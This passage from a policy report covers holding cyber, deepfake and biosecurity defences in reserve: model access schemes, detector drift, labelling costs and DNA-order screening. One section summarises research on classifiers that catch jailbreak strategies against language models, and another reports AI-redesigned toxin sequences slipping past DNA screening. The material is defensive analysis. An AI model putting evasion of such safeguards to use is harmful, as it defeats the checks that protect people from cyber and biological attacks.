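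A locally hosted model avoids that problem. It also keeps the attacker's data, including any stolen passwords, on the defender's own systems, which verified access to a hosted model does not. Hugging Face drew this lesson and advised defenders to have a capable model "vetted and ready before an incident". Four days later, one of its employees published a practical guide for corporate security teams, Boudier (2026), *Be Ready Before the Attack*.

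A medium-sized company can afford the hardware for this. Two of Amazon's eight-chip H200 servers would hold a trillion-parameter model, with room left for working memory, and cost about $1,900 a day to rent. The company can store the model's files cheaply and rent the servers when an incident occurs, provided it has arranged the rental beforehand. If two engineers, each costing $5,000 a week, spend a week every quarter installing the latest open model and testing it for a day on the rented servers, each update costs about $12,000 and a year's upkeep about $48,000. A small firm or a school district would have to share the arrangement with others.

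Besides a model, Hugging Face's agents needed software to feed them the log, divide the work and collect the results. The company's engineers could assemble this quickly because they build AI tools for a living. A hospital's IT department would need to have installed the software and tested it on an old log before an attack. The test should use real attack material, because a model that answers general security questions may still block the commands an investigator has to give it.

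An agreed contact would have been of limited help, because OpenAI and Hugging Face were talking on 16 July and still took four days to connect their two investigations. A list of credentials finally linked the two. An agreement to exchange such technical traces at the first contact would probably have saved most of that time. The delay did no obvious harm, since the attack had ended on 13 July, but a similar delay could do harm while an attack was still spreading. In its technical report on the incident, OpenAI lists a more centralised incident-response process among its planned reforms.

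### Which defenders get access, and on what terms

Anthropic's Project Glasswing is the largest scheme of this kind with published results. Anthropic started it on 7 April 2026 with Claude Mythos Preview, a model it considered too good at hacking to release. Under the terms set out in Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), eleven launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft and the Linux Foundation, and more than 40 other organisations could use the model to look for flaws in software that many people depend on. Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits and gave $4 million to open-source security groups. Once the credits ran out, participants would pay $25 per million tokens (word fragments) of input and $125 per million of output.

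In June Anthropic added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Project Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water and health care. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) says that each had to meet security requirements first. Anthropic estimated that, for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Limiting access to such organisations is a sensible way to ration a scarce tool, but it excludes nearly everyone who will have to investigate a break-in. Anthropic expects hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need such tools.

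Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) announced a broader arrangement on 6 October. The company's ordinary models still block most cyber work, but vetted security teams can now apply for one of three levels of access. The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026) gives results for Claude Opus 5.5 on 50 test tasks:

| Access | Work it covers | Tasks blocked |
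|---|---|---|
| Ordinary account | General use | 50 |
| Defense Access | Incident response, taking malware apart, confirming flaws | 46 |
| Red Team Access | The same, plus authorised attacks on a client's systems | 0 |

The top level, Specialized Access, has the fewest safeguards, and Glasswing's members are moving to it.

Hugging Face was doing incident response, which falls under Defense Access. The safeguards at that level still blocked 46 of the 50 tasks. Most of the tasks were probably attacks. If so, the level works as intended and might let an investigator's log through. But a team that enrols at this level cannot assume this, and should test it with an old attack log before relying on it. Users also give up some privacy by accepting closer monitoring in exchange for looser filters, as LeMagIT's *Cybersécurité et IA* (2026) describes.

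OpenAI has a programme for defenders called Daybreak. In February 2026 it opened Trusted Access for Cyber, a verification scheme with identity checks and $10 million in credits. On 7 May it released GPT-5.5-Cyber, a more permissive model for security work. HaystackID, in a commentary on Glasswing's expansion, suggests that insurers may start to charge more to companies outside such programmes. If they do, enrolment will look more like an ordinary business expense than an emergency measure.

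### Finding flaws has become easier than fixing them

On 22 May an update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that partners had found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their software in the first weeks. Anthropic had also scanned over 1,000 open-source projects, in which Mythos Preview flagged 6,202 possible serious flaws. Reviewers, nearly all from independent security firms, checked 1,752 of these and found that 90.6% were real and 62.4% were both real and serious.

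Fixing the flaws went slowly. Anthropic had reported 530 serious ones to the projects' maintainers, and 75 of these had patches. A patch took two weeks on average. Some maintainers, many of them volunteers, asked Anthropic to send reports more slowly. The shortfall was partly due to timing, because industry convention allows 90 days for a fix.

The 90 days have long passed for those early reports. In *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026), VulnCheck, a company that tracks software flaws, counted 37,966 findings reported by Anthropic as of 9 November. Only 217 were marked "fixed". Since September, Anthropic had added nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes. VulnCheck also counted 1,654 duplicates. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports.

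These figures probably make the programme look worse than it is. Anthropic warned in May that its count was missing some fixes, because maintainers often patch a flaw without announcing it. VulnCheck's count also leaves out much of the work partners do on their own code. The Hacker News reports that Anthropic, relying partly on a survey, says Glasswing uncovered at least 129,000 verified flaws between April and July. A company can repair code it owns without asking anyone. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, and business customers used an ordinary Claude model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in their own software in three weeks.

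Even allowing for this, flaws in open-source code have been found faster than they have been fixed, and a known flaw remains dangerous until it is patched. In October, Anthropic (2026) conceded that the project had not yet reduced cyber risk enough, and announced free scanning for open-source projects and on-site engineers for operators of power grids and water systems. AI can help write the patches, but somebody still has to review them. The Hacker News cites tests by the security company Veracode in which roughly 44% of AI coding tasks introduced a security weakness.

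A US executive order of June 2026 calls for an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse. This would help software maintainers, who are the bottleneck, if it removed duplicate reports, checked which flaws were real and sent maintainers a short list with tested patches. If it only collected more reports, it would add to the backlog. Operation Patchlight, a proposal from the Institute for Progress, would patch widely used software ahead of attackers. Glasswing's record suggests that most of Patchlight's money should go to repairs.

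Engineers who prepare patches could be held in reserve, though the patches themselves should not be. If a new model exposed thousands of flaws at once, engineers who already know the most important open-source projects could help clear the backlog. Their employers would have to agree in advance to lend them for a few weeks, and maintainers would have to agree in advance to accept their help.

### What became of the AI Cyber Challenge systems

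The best test of whether tools like these stay usable in reserve comes from the AI Cyber Challenge, a two-year competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. In the final, held in August 2025, seven teams entered systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. The organisers had planted flaws in copies of real open-source programs, 54 million lines of code in all. A system scored points for showing a flaw was real and for writing a patch that removed it without breaking the program.

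Together the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 real flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11. DARPA put the average cost at about $152 per task, and a patch took 45 minutes on average. Team Atlanta, a group from Georgia Tech, Samsung Research and two Korean universities, won the $4 million first prize. All seven teams then released their systems for anyone to use.

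Although the systems were released for free, Team Atlanta later reported that all seven were largely unusable outside the teams that had built them, because each depended on cloud infrastructure that DARPA had set up for the competition and that no longer exists. The team has since built a framework, OSS-CRS, that lets such systems run on other machines. After moving its own entry to the framework, the team found ten previously unknown bugs in eight open-source projects.

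General models can now do much of what made the finalists special. Within eight months of the final, Mythos Preview had found thousands of serious flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser. One was a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Anthropic reports that another was in the video software FFmpeg, in a line of code that automated tests had run five million times without detecting it. These results come from a different test than DARPA's, so they don't show how much better the newer model is. But a defender choosing a tool in late 2026 would be unlikely to start with a system designed around the models of mid-2025.

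Some of the finalists' work should last longer. To check a patch, a system has to build the program, trigger the flaw, apply the change and confirm that everything else still runs. The software that carries out these steps will still be needed when language models improve. The finalists' systems already used general language models for part of the work, so an owner can replace the model and keep the rest. Anthropic now gives qualifying security teams a similar set of tools, which maps a program, sends copies of the model to search its parts, and sorts the findings. A tool like this is worth storing if it can use next year's model without being rebuilt, and if someone runs it often enough to notice when the machines it depends on are no longer available.

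### How quickly a stored model falls behind

The Institute for Progress estimates that AI's cyber capabilities double about every five months, which is among the faster estimates. In December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute put the figure at roughly eight months. Such estimates usually measure the length of the tasks a model can finish, based on how long a human expert would need to do them. A doubling means that a model that could do two-hour tasks can now do four-hour tasks.

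The institute estimated in August that open-weight models trail the frontier by eight months. If the length of task the best model can finish doubles every five months, a model that far behind would manage tasks about a third as long. On the slower British figure, a doubling every eight months, it would manage tasks half as long. If its owner leaves it unchanged for a year, it will be 20 months behind. The best model could then finish tasks 16 times as long if the doubling time is five months, or nearly six times as long if it is eight.

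The lag is uncertain and depends on which models are compared. In June, two security companies, Graphistry and Semgrep, found that GLM-5.2 matched leading US models at investigating incidents and finding flaws, according to Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026). This was within about two months of the release of GPT-5.5, one of those US models. The gap with the unreleased Mythos Preview was wider. Anthropic predicted in early June that many other AI companies would have models of that class in six to twelve months.

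These figures are less alarming for a defender than they look, because a model that can read an attack log today will still be able to read one next year. The danger is that newer attackers will leave longer and more confusing trails, with better decoys, and the older model will miss something. A refresh costs only $12,000, so doing one every quarter is easy to justify even for a tool that loses half its relative ability in five months. Access to a hosted model needs even less upkeep if the agreement covers new versions automatically, as Anthropic's verification programme does.

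### If the access leaks

Anyone who gives defenders an unrestricted model has to expect that some attackers will get it too. A small group of unauthorised users gained access to Mythos Preview on the day Anthropic announced it, according to Reuters' *Anthropic’s Mythos model accessed by unauthorized users, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed where to find the model from previously leaked details of the company's practices. The group reportedly did not use the model for cyberattacks, but it still had access two weeks later, even though this was Anthropic's most carefully restricted model.

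More members mean more leaks. Suppose each organisation has a one-in-a-thousand chance of leaking its access in a given year, an invented and perhaps generous figure. With 200 members, roughly Glasswing's size after the June expansion, the chance of at least one leak in a year is 18%. With 100,000 members, there would be about a hundred leaks a year. Monitoring and cancelling accounts limit the damage from each leak, but neither is possible once somebody has copied an open-weight model.

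How much a leak helps attackers depends on what they could use anyway. The investor David Sacks, who has advised President Trump on AI, argued after the Hugging Face incident that there was "no reason to limit American models on tasks that Chinese models handle without issue" (quoted in SiliconANGLE, 2026). He cited a developer's claim that Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had fixed 15 critical bugs that OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would not work on. That is one user's report, but Sacks's reasoning is sound for tasks at which the free model is as good. It does not apply to a model like Mythos Preview, which in April could do things that no downloadable model could. Hugging Face itself wrote that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on hosted models.

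The evidence on both sides is thin. One leak led to no known attack, and one group of defenders lost an unknown amount of time before finding a substitute. Still, reading an attack log is among the least dangerous uses to permit, because the model examines an attack that has already happened and doesn't have to invent a new one. Pre-clearing many thousands of defenders to use a model for reading attack logs seems worth the risk, provided the model is no better at attacking than those anyone can download. Access to the strongest models should be limited to a short list of members, closely monitored and quick to cancel. The restrictions on each model should have a review date. If the eight-month estimate is about right, an attacker can probably download a comparable model by then, so blocking a vetted investigator gains very little.

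## Detectors for fake media and malicious software

A detector is a model that sorts files, recordings or requests into harmful and harmless. Retraining one takes few chips, so keeping it current depends mainly on a supply of new examples.

### How detectors learn and why they drift

Developers train a detector on thousands of examples whose origin they know, such as genuine videos and videos from a generator. Training adjusts the detector until its scores separate the two groups. The operator then chooses a threshold, and the detector flags every file that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more fakes but also causes more false alarms.

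Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a small set of new examples. The model has already learned the features of ordinary faces, voices or programs, so it needs far fewer examples of a new kind of fake or malicious program than an untrained model would. Developers often mix in old examples, because a model trained further only on new ones tends to become less accurate on the old ones.

A detector can become less accurate even if nobody is trying to beat it. Companies release new video generators because customers want better video, and criminals write new families of malware, which are groups of programs that share code. *SEED* (2026) notes that ordinary apps also gain new functions, which can make them look unfamiliar to an old detector. In *Tracing and Relearning Detection Evidence in Text-to-Speech Systems* (2026), researchers updated one part of a speech generator without using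 any detector. Existing detectors then made more errors on the generated speech, although its measured quality stayed about the same.

Adversaries also adapt to the detector itself. Malware authors often submit early versions of their programs to public detection services, according to research cited in *Trident* (2026). Retraining on each new generator deals with ordinary change, but an adversary who can query the detector will adapt to the update too. The detector's owner therefore also needs to control who can test files against it. A detector held in reserve has an advantage because outsiders cannot probe it before activation. Most measurements of drift do not separate ordinary change from deliberate evasion, since a malware sample and its date do not show whether its author was avoiding a detector or just writing new code.

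### How fast malware detectors age

Researchers have measured drift longest in malware, where large collections of dated samples exist. For years, many of them shuffled all their samples, trained detectors on most of them and tested on the rest, which hid the drift. In real use, a detector has to recognise next year's malware after training only on this year's, but a shuffled training set includes samples newer than the ones it is tested on, and usually contains a relative of every program in the test set.

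Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018), in *TESSERACT*, showed how much difference this makes. They collected 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about a tenth of them malicious, and compared shuffled tests with tests in time order, in which the detectors trained on 2014 and faced the next two years. They scored the detectors by F1, which combines precision (the share of alarms that are correct) with recall (the share of malware caught):

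F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall).

One detector's F1 fell from 0.91 in the shuffled test to 0.58 in time order, and another's fell from 0.83 to 0.32. To compare detectors over a whole period, Pendlebury and colleagues defined the area under time, or AUT. If *f*(*k*) is the F1 in month *k* and there are *N* months, then

AUT = [1 ÷ (N − 1)] × Σ [f(k) + f(k + 1)] ÷ 2,

where the sum runs from *k* = 1 to *N* − 1. AUT is the average height of the performance curve, and a detector that stays perfect scores 1. The average can conceal a collapse. A detector that is perfect for a year and useless for the next scores about 0.5, and so does one that is mediocre throughout, but only the first is worth having on a shelf for six months.

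Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) extended *TESSERACT* to 259,230 apps and four test years. A detector trained on 2014 data had an AUT of 0.50 over those years, compared with an F1 of 0.85 in a shuffled test. Its score held at about 0.74 for the first nine months, fell to 0.50 early in the second year and reached 0.31, less than half its initial level, early in the third. It partly recovered, then dropped to 0.14 in the last quarter. A deep-learning detector had done better over two years in the 2018 study, but the two were level over four years. Kan and colleagues found less drift in Windows and PDF malware.

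Those samples are now at least eight years old, but newer collections show the same pattern. *LAMDA* (2025) covers more than a million Android apps and 1,380 malware families from 2013 to 2025, and standard detectors lose accuracy over that period. *McNdroid* (2026), which covers the same years, reports a partial remedy. Detectors that combined an app's code, its behaviour in a test environment and the structure of its function calls performed better over long gaps than detectors that used only the best of the three.

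### Labelling is the bottleneck

Retraining requires labels, and somebody has to work out what each new program does. Pendlebury and colleagues cite an estimate that an average company can label 80 samples a day by hand. They tested what happens when analysts label only the apps about which the detector is least certain, and then retrain it every month:

| Share of new apps labelled | Apps labelled in two years | Days of work at 80 a day | AUT |
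|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0.58 |
| 1% | 709 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 10% | 7,189 | 90 | 0.80 |
| All | 71,988 | 900 | 0.82 |

Nine days of work therefore achieved more than half the gain that full labelling would have brought. In another test, the detector quarantined apps when its confidence was low instead of classifying them. This raised the AUT to 0.72 without any new labels, but left 10,283 apps, about one in seven, in quarantine. An owner who activates an old detector in an emergency could use this setting on the first day, while analysts start labelling.

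*Label-efficient Training Updates for Malware Detection over Time* (Minnei, Manca and colleagues, 2026) compared eight ways of choosing which samples to label. On Windows files, a detector that was never retrained had an average F1 of 0.66, and one retrained on every label had 0.91. Retraining with labels for a well-chosen 10% of files gave 0.90. Part of the gain from retraining reflects the small initial training set, which covered only one month of files, rather than the detector becoming outdated. On Android apps, where the initial training set covered a longer period, the best method with 10% of the labels slightly outperformed full labelling, at 0.86 against 0.85.

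Labelling even 10% of the files can be too much work. The Windows collection has 1.5 million files from two annual releases, or about 62,500 a month if they are spread evenly over two years. One company would need 78 working days to label 10% of each month's files. It could label 1% in eight days, which would give an F1 of 0.78 with the best method.

Automatic labels are a poor substitute for analysts' labels. Minnei and colleagues also let the detector label new files itself whenever it was confident, then retrained it on those labels. On the Windows files, the F1 score was about 0.60, worse than with no retraining, because retraining reinforced the detector's mistakes. Commercial antivirus verdicts are more independent, but Pendlebury and colleagues note that they take about a year to settle. An owner planning for an emergency therefore needs analysts on call to label new files.

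### Fake images, audio and video

Detectors of fake media have a shorter and worse record. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that people had encountered online. Most of it came from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit detection service, who submitted items they suspected were fake, and some came from posts that readers had flagged on X. The collection has 45 hours of video, 56.5 hours of audio and 1,975 images, from 88 websites and in 52 languages. Seven people labelled the items, mainly by tracing them to their original sources, and left out any they could not classify.

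Chandra and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the probability that a detector gives a random fake a higher score than a random genuine item. Guessing gives 0.5. On average, the AUC of open-source detectors was 50% lower than on older test sets for video, 48% lower for audio and 45% lower for images. Chandra and colleagues then fine-tuned the detectors on 60% of the collection and tested them on the rest. The table follows the open detector that did best after fine-tuning in each medium:

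| Medium | AUC on older test sets | AUC on Deepfake-Eval-2024 | AUC after fine-tuning | Best commercial detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video | 0.96 | 0.63 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Audio | 1.00 | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.93 |
| Images | 0.98 | 0.53 | 0.73 | 0.90 |

After fine-tuning, the open video and audio detectors performed as well as the best commercial products, which suggests that the products' advantage comes mainly from their training data. The image detectors improved less, probably because they had only about 1,200 training examples.

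Users submitted items to the collection that they could not judge themselves, so the fakes are harder than average and detectors look worse than they would in ordinary use. The analysts relied partly on commercial detectors to label doubtful audio, which favours those products. The result for fine-tuning may be too favourable because the detectors were trained and tested on fakes from the same year, a kind of test that malware researchers have learned to distrust.

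In *Performance Decay in Deepfake Detection* (2025), Richings, Leblanc and colleagues at the Alan Turing Institute trained a video detector on one version of a dataset and tested it on the next, whose fakes came from techniques about six months newer. The share of fakes it caught fell from 98.7% to 64.2%. If the decline were exponential, the share would halve in about ten months, compared with roughly two years for the Android detector's F1 score.

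The newer dataset also included fakes animated from a single photograph, which the older one lacked. The AUC fell from 0.997 to 0.902, a much smaller drop than in the share of fakes caught. The detector still ranked most fakes above most genuine videos, but many fakes now scored below its threshold. An owner with a small labelled sample of the new fakes could catch more of them by lowering the threshold, without retraining, though this would raise more false alarms.

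A half-life may be the wrong way to describe a detector's decline. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) found that time had no separate effect on trust in a detector's scores after accounting for how well the detector handled each generator, although the paper began from the idea that trust declines with time. A detector can keep working through a year of minor releases and then fail as soon as a very different generator comes out.

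That seems to have happened with video. In *DF26*, Shykula, Yermakov and colleagues (2026) tested nine published detectors on clips of people speaking in public, made with seven generators released between July 2025 and March 2026. All nine detectors had been trained on a 2019 dataset of altered faces, whereas the new generators create the whole scene. The best detector had an AUC of 0.70, compared with 0.90 on a 2025 collection of face fakes, and several performed close to chance. Human volunteers, mostly students at technical universities, did little better, recognising 53% of the fakes and 76% of the genuine clips.

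Shykula and colleagues then retrained the best detector on clips from one new generator and tested it on other scenes from all seven generators. Its average AUC rose from 0.76 to 0.82, and it scored at least 0.93 on three of the four commercial generators, though it had trained on none of them. Training on a second generator instead gave an average of 0.77, and training on a third gave 0.72. Nobody could have known in advance which generator would work, so a sensible update would include clips from several.

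Detectors that are constantly retrained do better. Miyachi and Uys (2026), in *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection*, describe a commercial detector from their company, BitMind, whose training data includes output from new generators within hours of their appearance. Over successive versions, its AUC on generators unknown to the oldest version rose from 0.842 to 0.902 for images and from 0.864 to 0.936 for video. The company was testing its own product, but it also reported that the detector caught only 24% of the fake videos in Deepfake-Eval-2024 when the threshold was set so that 1% of genuine videos raised an alarm.

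Such a detector would be hard to use at scale. If a platform checked a million videos, 1% of them fake, the detector would catch 2,400 of the 10,000 fakes and raise 9,900 false alarms, so about four out of five alarms would be wrong. This is tolerable if flagged videos go to a human reviewer, but not if they are deleted automatically.

Speech detectors do better in published tests. *Teffic-Audio* (2026) presents one trained only on open data, with an equal error rate (the rate at which misses and false alarms are equally frequent) of 1.5% across 14 test sets. But *Audio Deepfake Detection in the Age of Advanced Text-to-Speech models* (2026) points out that most research uses neutral speech read aloud, while newer generators can also laugh, sigh and whisper.

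### Learning from a handful of examples

Few samples of a new threat exist at first, so a prepared detector is more useful if it can adapt from only a few. The most encouraging result comes from misuse detectors, which check requests to a language model and block those that try to evade its safeguards. *Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) gave such a detector one successful example of each of six evasion strategies.

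In their best defence, a language model wrote up to a thousand variations on each strategy. The researchers fine-tuned the detector on these variations and on harmless requests, then set its threshold so that the system refused no more requests than before. The update cut the success rate of further attempts by 99.6% for the same strategy and by 93.6% for a variant the detector had not seen. Writing more variations helped much more than using a better model to write them.

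The test was easier than real use. Peng and colleagues assumed that the company could recognise a successful evasion when it later reviewed the answers. The harmless requests in training and testing came from the same collection, which probably kept false alarms low. The researchers also fixed the variants beforehand, so nobody designed new attacks against the updated detector. Still, the method suits a reserve well, because the owner can build and rehearse the whole procedure before any new strategy appears.

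Later work applies the same idea to media, usually with real samples from the new generator instead of generated variations:

- Álvarez Urueña (2025), in *Supervised Contrastive Learning for Few-Shot AI-Generated Image Detection and Attribution*, reached 91.3% accuracy on unfamiliar generators with 150 images per class.
- *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* (2026) reports catching 96.2% of fake faces from eight recent generators after ten samples, and 99.6% after a hundred.
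- *EvoKnow* (2026) reports average accuracy of 97–99% with ten images from each new generator.
- *Fleet* (2026) describes five updates in a row, after which accuracy on the original images had slipped only from 99.98% to 99.78%.
- *IncrementDET* (2026) extends the approach to music. Its detector learned each new generator from a few samples, more accurately and at much lower cost than a leading general detector.

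Ten samples may be enough in a laboratory, but some of these figures are weaker evidence than they appear. The test set in *Harnessing CLIP and DINO* contains only fakes, so a detector that called every image fake would score 100%. *EvoKnow* uses a benchmark called GenImage, and Miyachi and Uys mention a later analysis in which differences in compression and image size revealed which of its images were fake. *Revisiting Deepfake Detection* (2025) found that even the best of 618 updating methods and settings did no better than guessing on generators three steps beyond the last update. Even an update that needs few samples therefore has to be repeated for nearly every important new generator.

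### From the first sample to a deployed update

Suppose a journalist reports a suspicious video, and investigators trace it to a video generator released the week before. The table compares an owner who has a trained detector, a test set and a rehearsed procedure with one who has none. The collection times come from published figures, and the rest are rough assumptions.

| Step | Prepared owner | Unprepared owner |
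|---|---|---|
| Collecting fakes | 7 hours | 17 days |
| Checking labels and adding genuine videos | Half a day | 2 weeks |
| Training | Half a day | 4 days |
| Testing | 1 day | 2 weeks |
| Distributing the update | 1 day | 1 week |
| Total | About 3½ days | About 8 weeks |

The prepared owner can make its own fakes if the generator is public. The slowest open model in the tests by Shykula and colleagues took 33 minutes to make a five-second clip on one Nvidia H200 chip. At that speed, a server with eight of these chips would make 100 clips in seven hours, for less than $300 at Amazon's price. The unprepared owner needs closer to 5,793 fakes, the number in the newer training set that Richings and colleagues used. Making that many would take the same server 17 days. Using more servers would shorten this, so an owner can make up for some of the missing preparation by spending more money.

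People cannot reliably label the new fakes by eye, but the owner knows the correct labels for fakes it makes itself. Collecting genuine videos takes longer, because the owner needs permission to use them and they must include a mixture of languages, cameras and lighting.

Pre-training saves more time on collecting data than on computing. A stored test set shortens testing, which pre-training does not. The owner has to check that the update catches the new fakes, still catches old ones and doesn't flag genuine videos. Checking for false alarms needs the most material. If a detector raises no false alarms on *n* genuine videos, its owner can be 95% confident that the true false-alarm rate is below about 3 ÷ *n*, so showing that the rate is below 1% takes 300 genuine videos without a false alarm, and showing that it is below 0.1% takes 3,000.

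Updates to the detector can be distributed quickly if it runs on the owner's servers. This takes longer if election offices or banks have installed their own copies and must approve every change, so the owner should agree an emergency approval procedure with them beforehand.

The timetable is much longer if the attacker uses a private generator, because the detector's owner has to wait for enough fakes to circulate and analysts have to trace each one to its source. That could take weeks, and by then a fake meant to sway an election would already have had its effect. The timetable also starts only when somebody notices the first sample.

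### Which parts to store

A detector's trained weights are the least valuable part to store. Shykula and colleagues retrained their best detector from a general image model rather than from its old weights, using clips from a single scene type, for which they had only 71 genuine videos. With the best choice of generator, the retrained detector outperformed the version trained on thousands of older fakes. *Images as Tables* (Walter, Agnihotri and Keuper, 2026) describes a method that needs no retraining. A general image model converts each picture into numbers, and a second general model compares them with a small set of labelled examples, which the owner changes to update the detector. This method outperformed a leading detector by up to 8.2% when labels were scarce, but did 7.4% worse when they were plentiful.

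Old fakes are worth keeping because forgers can still use old generators. *Generalized Design Choices for Deepfake Detectors* (2025) describes retraining on everything collected as effective but expensive. But storage is cheap, and the archive's owner can decide later how much of it to use for retraining.

A test set keeps part of its value because its genuine recordings age slowly, though the owner should add some from new phones and cameras. The fakes age as fast as the detector does, and an outdated set gives false assurance. The detectors that failed on the new videos had scored up to 0.94 on a face-fake collection published a year earlier. *What Do Deepfake Benchmarks Measure?* (2026) cites evidence that much of the apparent progress on such benchmarks comes from detectors exploiting accidental differences between the real and fake examples. The owner should keep the test set private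 so that vendors and forgers cannot tune their products to it.

The pipeline that produces labelled examples is the most valuable part. It consists of accounts with the main generators, permission to use genuine recordings, analysts who can trace a source, and software that turns their work into a tested update. None of this depends on a particular generator. If two engineers, at the $5,000 a week each assumed earlier, spend one week a quarter running the full procedure on the newest generator, the drills cost about $41,000 a year, including computing. That makes a detector affordable even if it loses half its value in ten months.

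A measured drop in performance can trigger an extra refresh. *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models* (2026) compares detectors that are never retrained, retrained on a schedule, or retrained only when an alarm indicates that the data have changed. Basing the alarm only on the detector's own confidence would be risky because, according to *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)*, confidence scores become unreliable on exactly the generators that the detector handles badly, unless the owner has labelled samples from them. It is safer to run 100 clips from every major new generator through the detector and start a refresh if it catches fewer than, say, 80%.

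Antivirus companies and large platforms run detectors every day, so they have no reason to hold them in reserve. A reserve suits organisations that need detectors only occasionally, such as an election authority that has to check videos for a few weeks every few years. Such an organisation would usually do better to sign a standby contract with a company that constantly updates its detector than to store its own model. It should still keep its own test set to check the results that vendors publish.

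### Signed records of origin

A provenance record identifies genuine media rather than fakes. A camera or editing program computes a short fingerprint of the file, adds details such as the date and device, and signs both with a secret key. Anyone with the matching public key can check who signed the file and whether it has changed since. The best-known standard comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity, an industry group. Unlike detectors, signatures do not become less reliable as generators improve.

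Its weakness is that most genuine media has no record. Suppose that 1% of videos are fake, that no fake has a valid record, and that a share *a* of genuine videos do. Then the chance that a video without a record is fake is

0.01 ÷ [0.01 + 0.99 × (1 − a)].

If 20% of genuine videos carry records, the chance that a video without one is fake is 1.2%, so a missing record shows almost nothing. That chance rises to 9% if 90% of genuine videos carry records, but it is only 50% even if 99% do. Richings and colleagues make a similar objection to watermarks, the hidden marks that some generators add to their output. Watermarks need near-universal adoption, and attackers can remove or imitate them. Richings and colleagues also expect tracking systems based on blockchains, which are shared public ledgers, to remain limited to specific uses.

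Signing media only for specific uses may be enough to prevent some of the worst cases. If a finance ministry signs every video it publishes, *a* is 100% for that source, and a bank can treat any unsigned announcement as suspect. The ministry has to protect its key. Software publishers have signed programs for decades, and attackers have sometimes stolen their keys. A signature also proves only who signed the video, not that its content is true.

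Provenance signing cannot be held in reserve. A detector can examine a video from last year, but a signature added today cannot show that the video was genuine when it was recorded. A ministry that wants this protection during a crisis has to start signing its videos beforehand and tell banks and newsrooms where to find its public key.

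## Screening DNA orders and detecting new pathogens

Detectors also guard against biological threats. Companies that make DNA use them to check customers' orders, and health agencies could use them to look for unfamiliar pathogens in sewage. Both work only while they are running, so a planner can hold in reserve only the ability to update them quickly.

### How DNA companies check an order

A biologist who wants a gene can send its sequence to a synthesis company, which makes the DNA and ships it within days. Some laboratories print DNA themselves on benchtop machines. IFP's *How to secure the DNA supply chain* calls DNA synthesis the most effective place to block a biological attack. Nearly every way of engineering a pandemic pathogen requires synthetic DNA, and only a few companies and countries can make complex genes.

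Companies that screen DNA orders check both the customer and the sequence, as *Strengthening global biosecurity for synthetic nucleic acid technology* (2026) explains. Staff confirm that the customer's institution is legitimate, that the customer is who they claim to be, and that the stated research makes sense. Software then compares the ordered DNA, and the protein it encodes, with a database of known pathogens and toxins. Orders that match closely enough get further review.

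Building the database is hard because governments mostly list dangerous organisms and toxins by name, without saying which stretches of DNA make them dangerous. *Developing a standard definition for sequences of concern* (2026) describes an attempt to agree on which stretches those are. Four screening systems gave the same answer on more than 80% of 1.1 million test sequences, and experts then wrote common rules for the disputed ones. The systems do better on clearer cases. *Inter-tool analysis of a NIST dataset* (Laird, Flyangolts and colleagues, 2025) reports that in a blind test by the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, every tool caught more than 95% of the dangerous sequences and classified more than 97% of all sequences correctly.

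AI can weaken screening that relies on resemblance to known harmful sequences. A protein is a chain of amino acids that folds into a shape, and the shape largely determines what the protein does. Quite different chains can fold into similar shapes, and AI design tools can now propose thousands of them. Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project* (2025) compares this to rewording a sentence without changing its meaning. Software that looks for the original sequence may not recognise the new one.

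### The 2025 update

In autumn 2023 Eric Horvitz, Microsoft's chief scientific officer, and his colleague Bruce Wittmann set out to test whether freely available design tools could get a known toxin past the screening of DNA orders. They worked with two DNA companies, Twist Bioscience and Integrated DNA Technologies (IDT), and with the developers of screening software at RTX BBN, Battelle and Aclid. A researcher from the University of Birmingham and the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a non-profit, also took part. *Science* published their results on 2 October 2025 as *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools* (Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, 2025).

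Researchers used computers to generate more than 75,000 variants of known dangerous proteins and submitted them to four commercial screening systems, without making any of the proteins, according to heise online's *Study*. Thousands of variants passed unnoticed. Microsoft's *Researchers find — and help fix — a hidden biosecurity threat* says that most redesigned versions of one toxin might have evaded the software. After an update, the tools caught 97% of the most dangerous sequences, GlobalSpec reports. The improvement was clearly large, but it can't be calculated from these figures because "most" is imprecise and refers to only one toxin.

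The update took ten months of confidential work, including its distribution to DNA companies around the world. On the timetable above, a prepared owner of a deepfake detector could finish an update in about three and a half days, but this group started without a procedure. Its members had to decide whom they could safely tell and invent a testing method. They asked Microsoft's security staff how software companies handle a flaw that has no patch yet. Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* (2025) adds that they delayed publication until the fixes were in wide use. Adoption was apparently still incomplete, as Particle News' *Microsoft led study exposes AI biosecurity gap*, an aggregator's summary, says three of the four providers deployed the update.

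### How well the update has lasted

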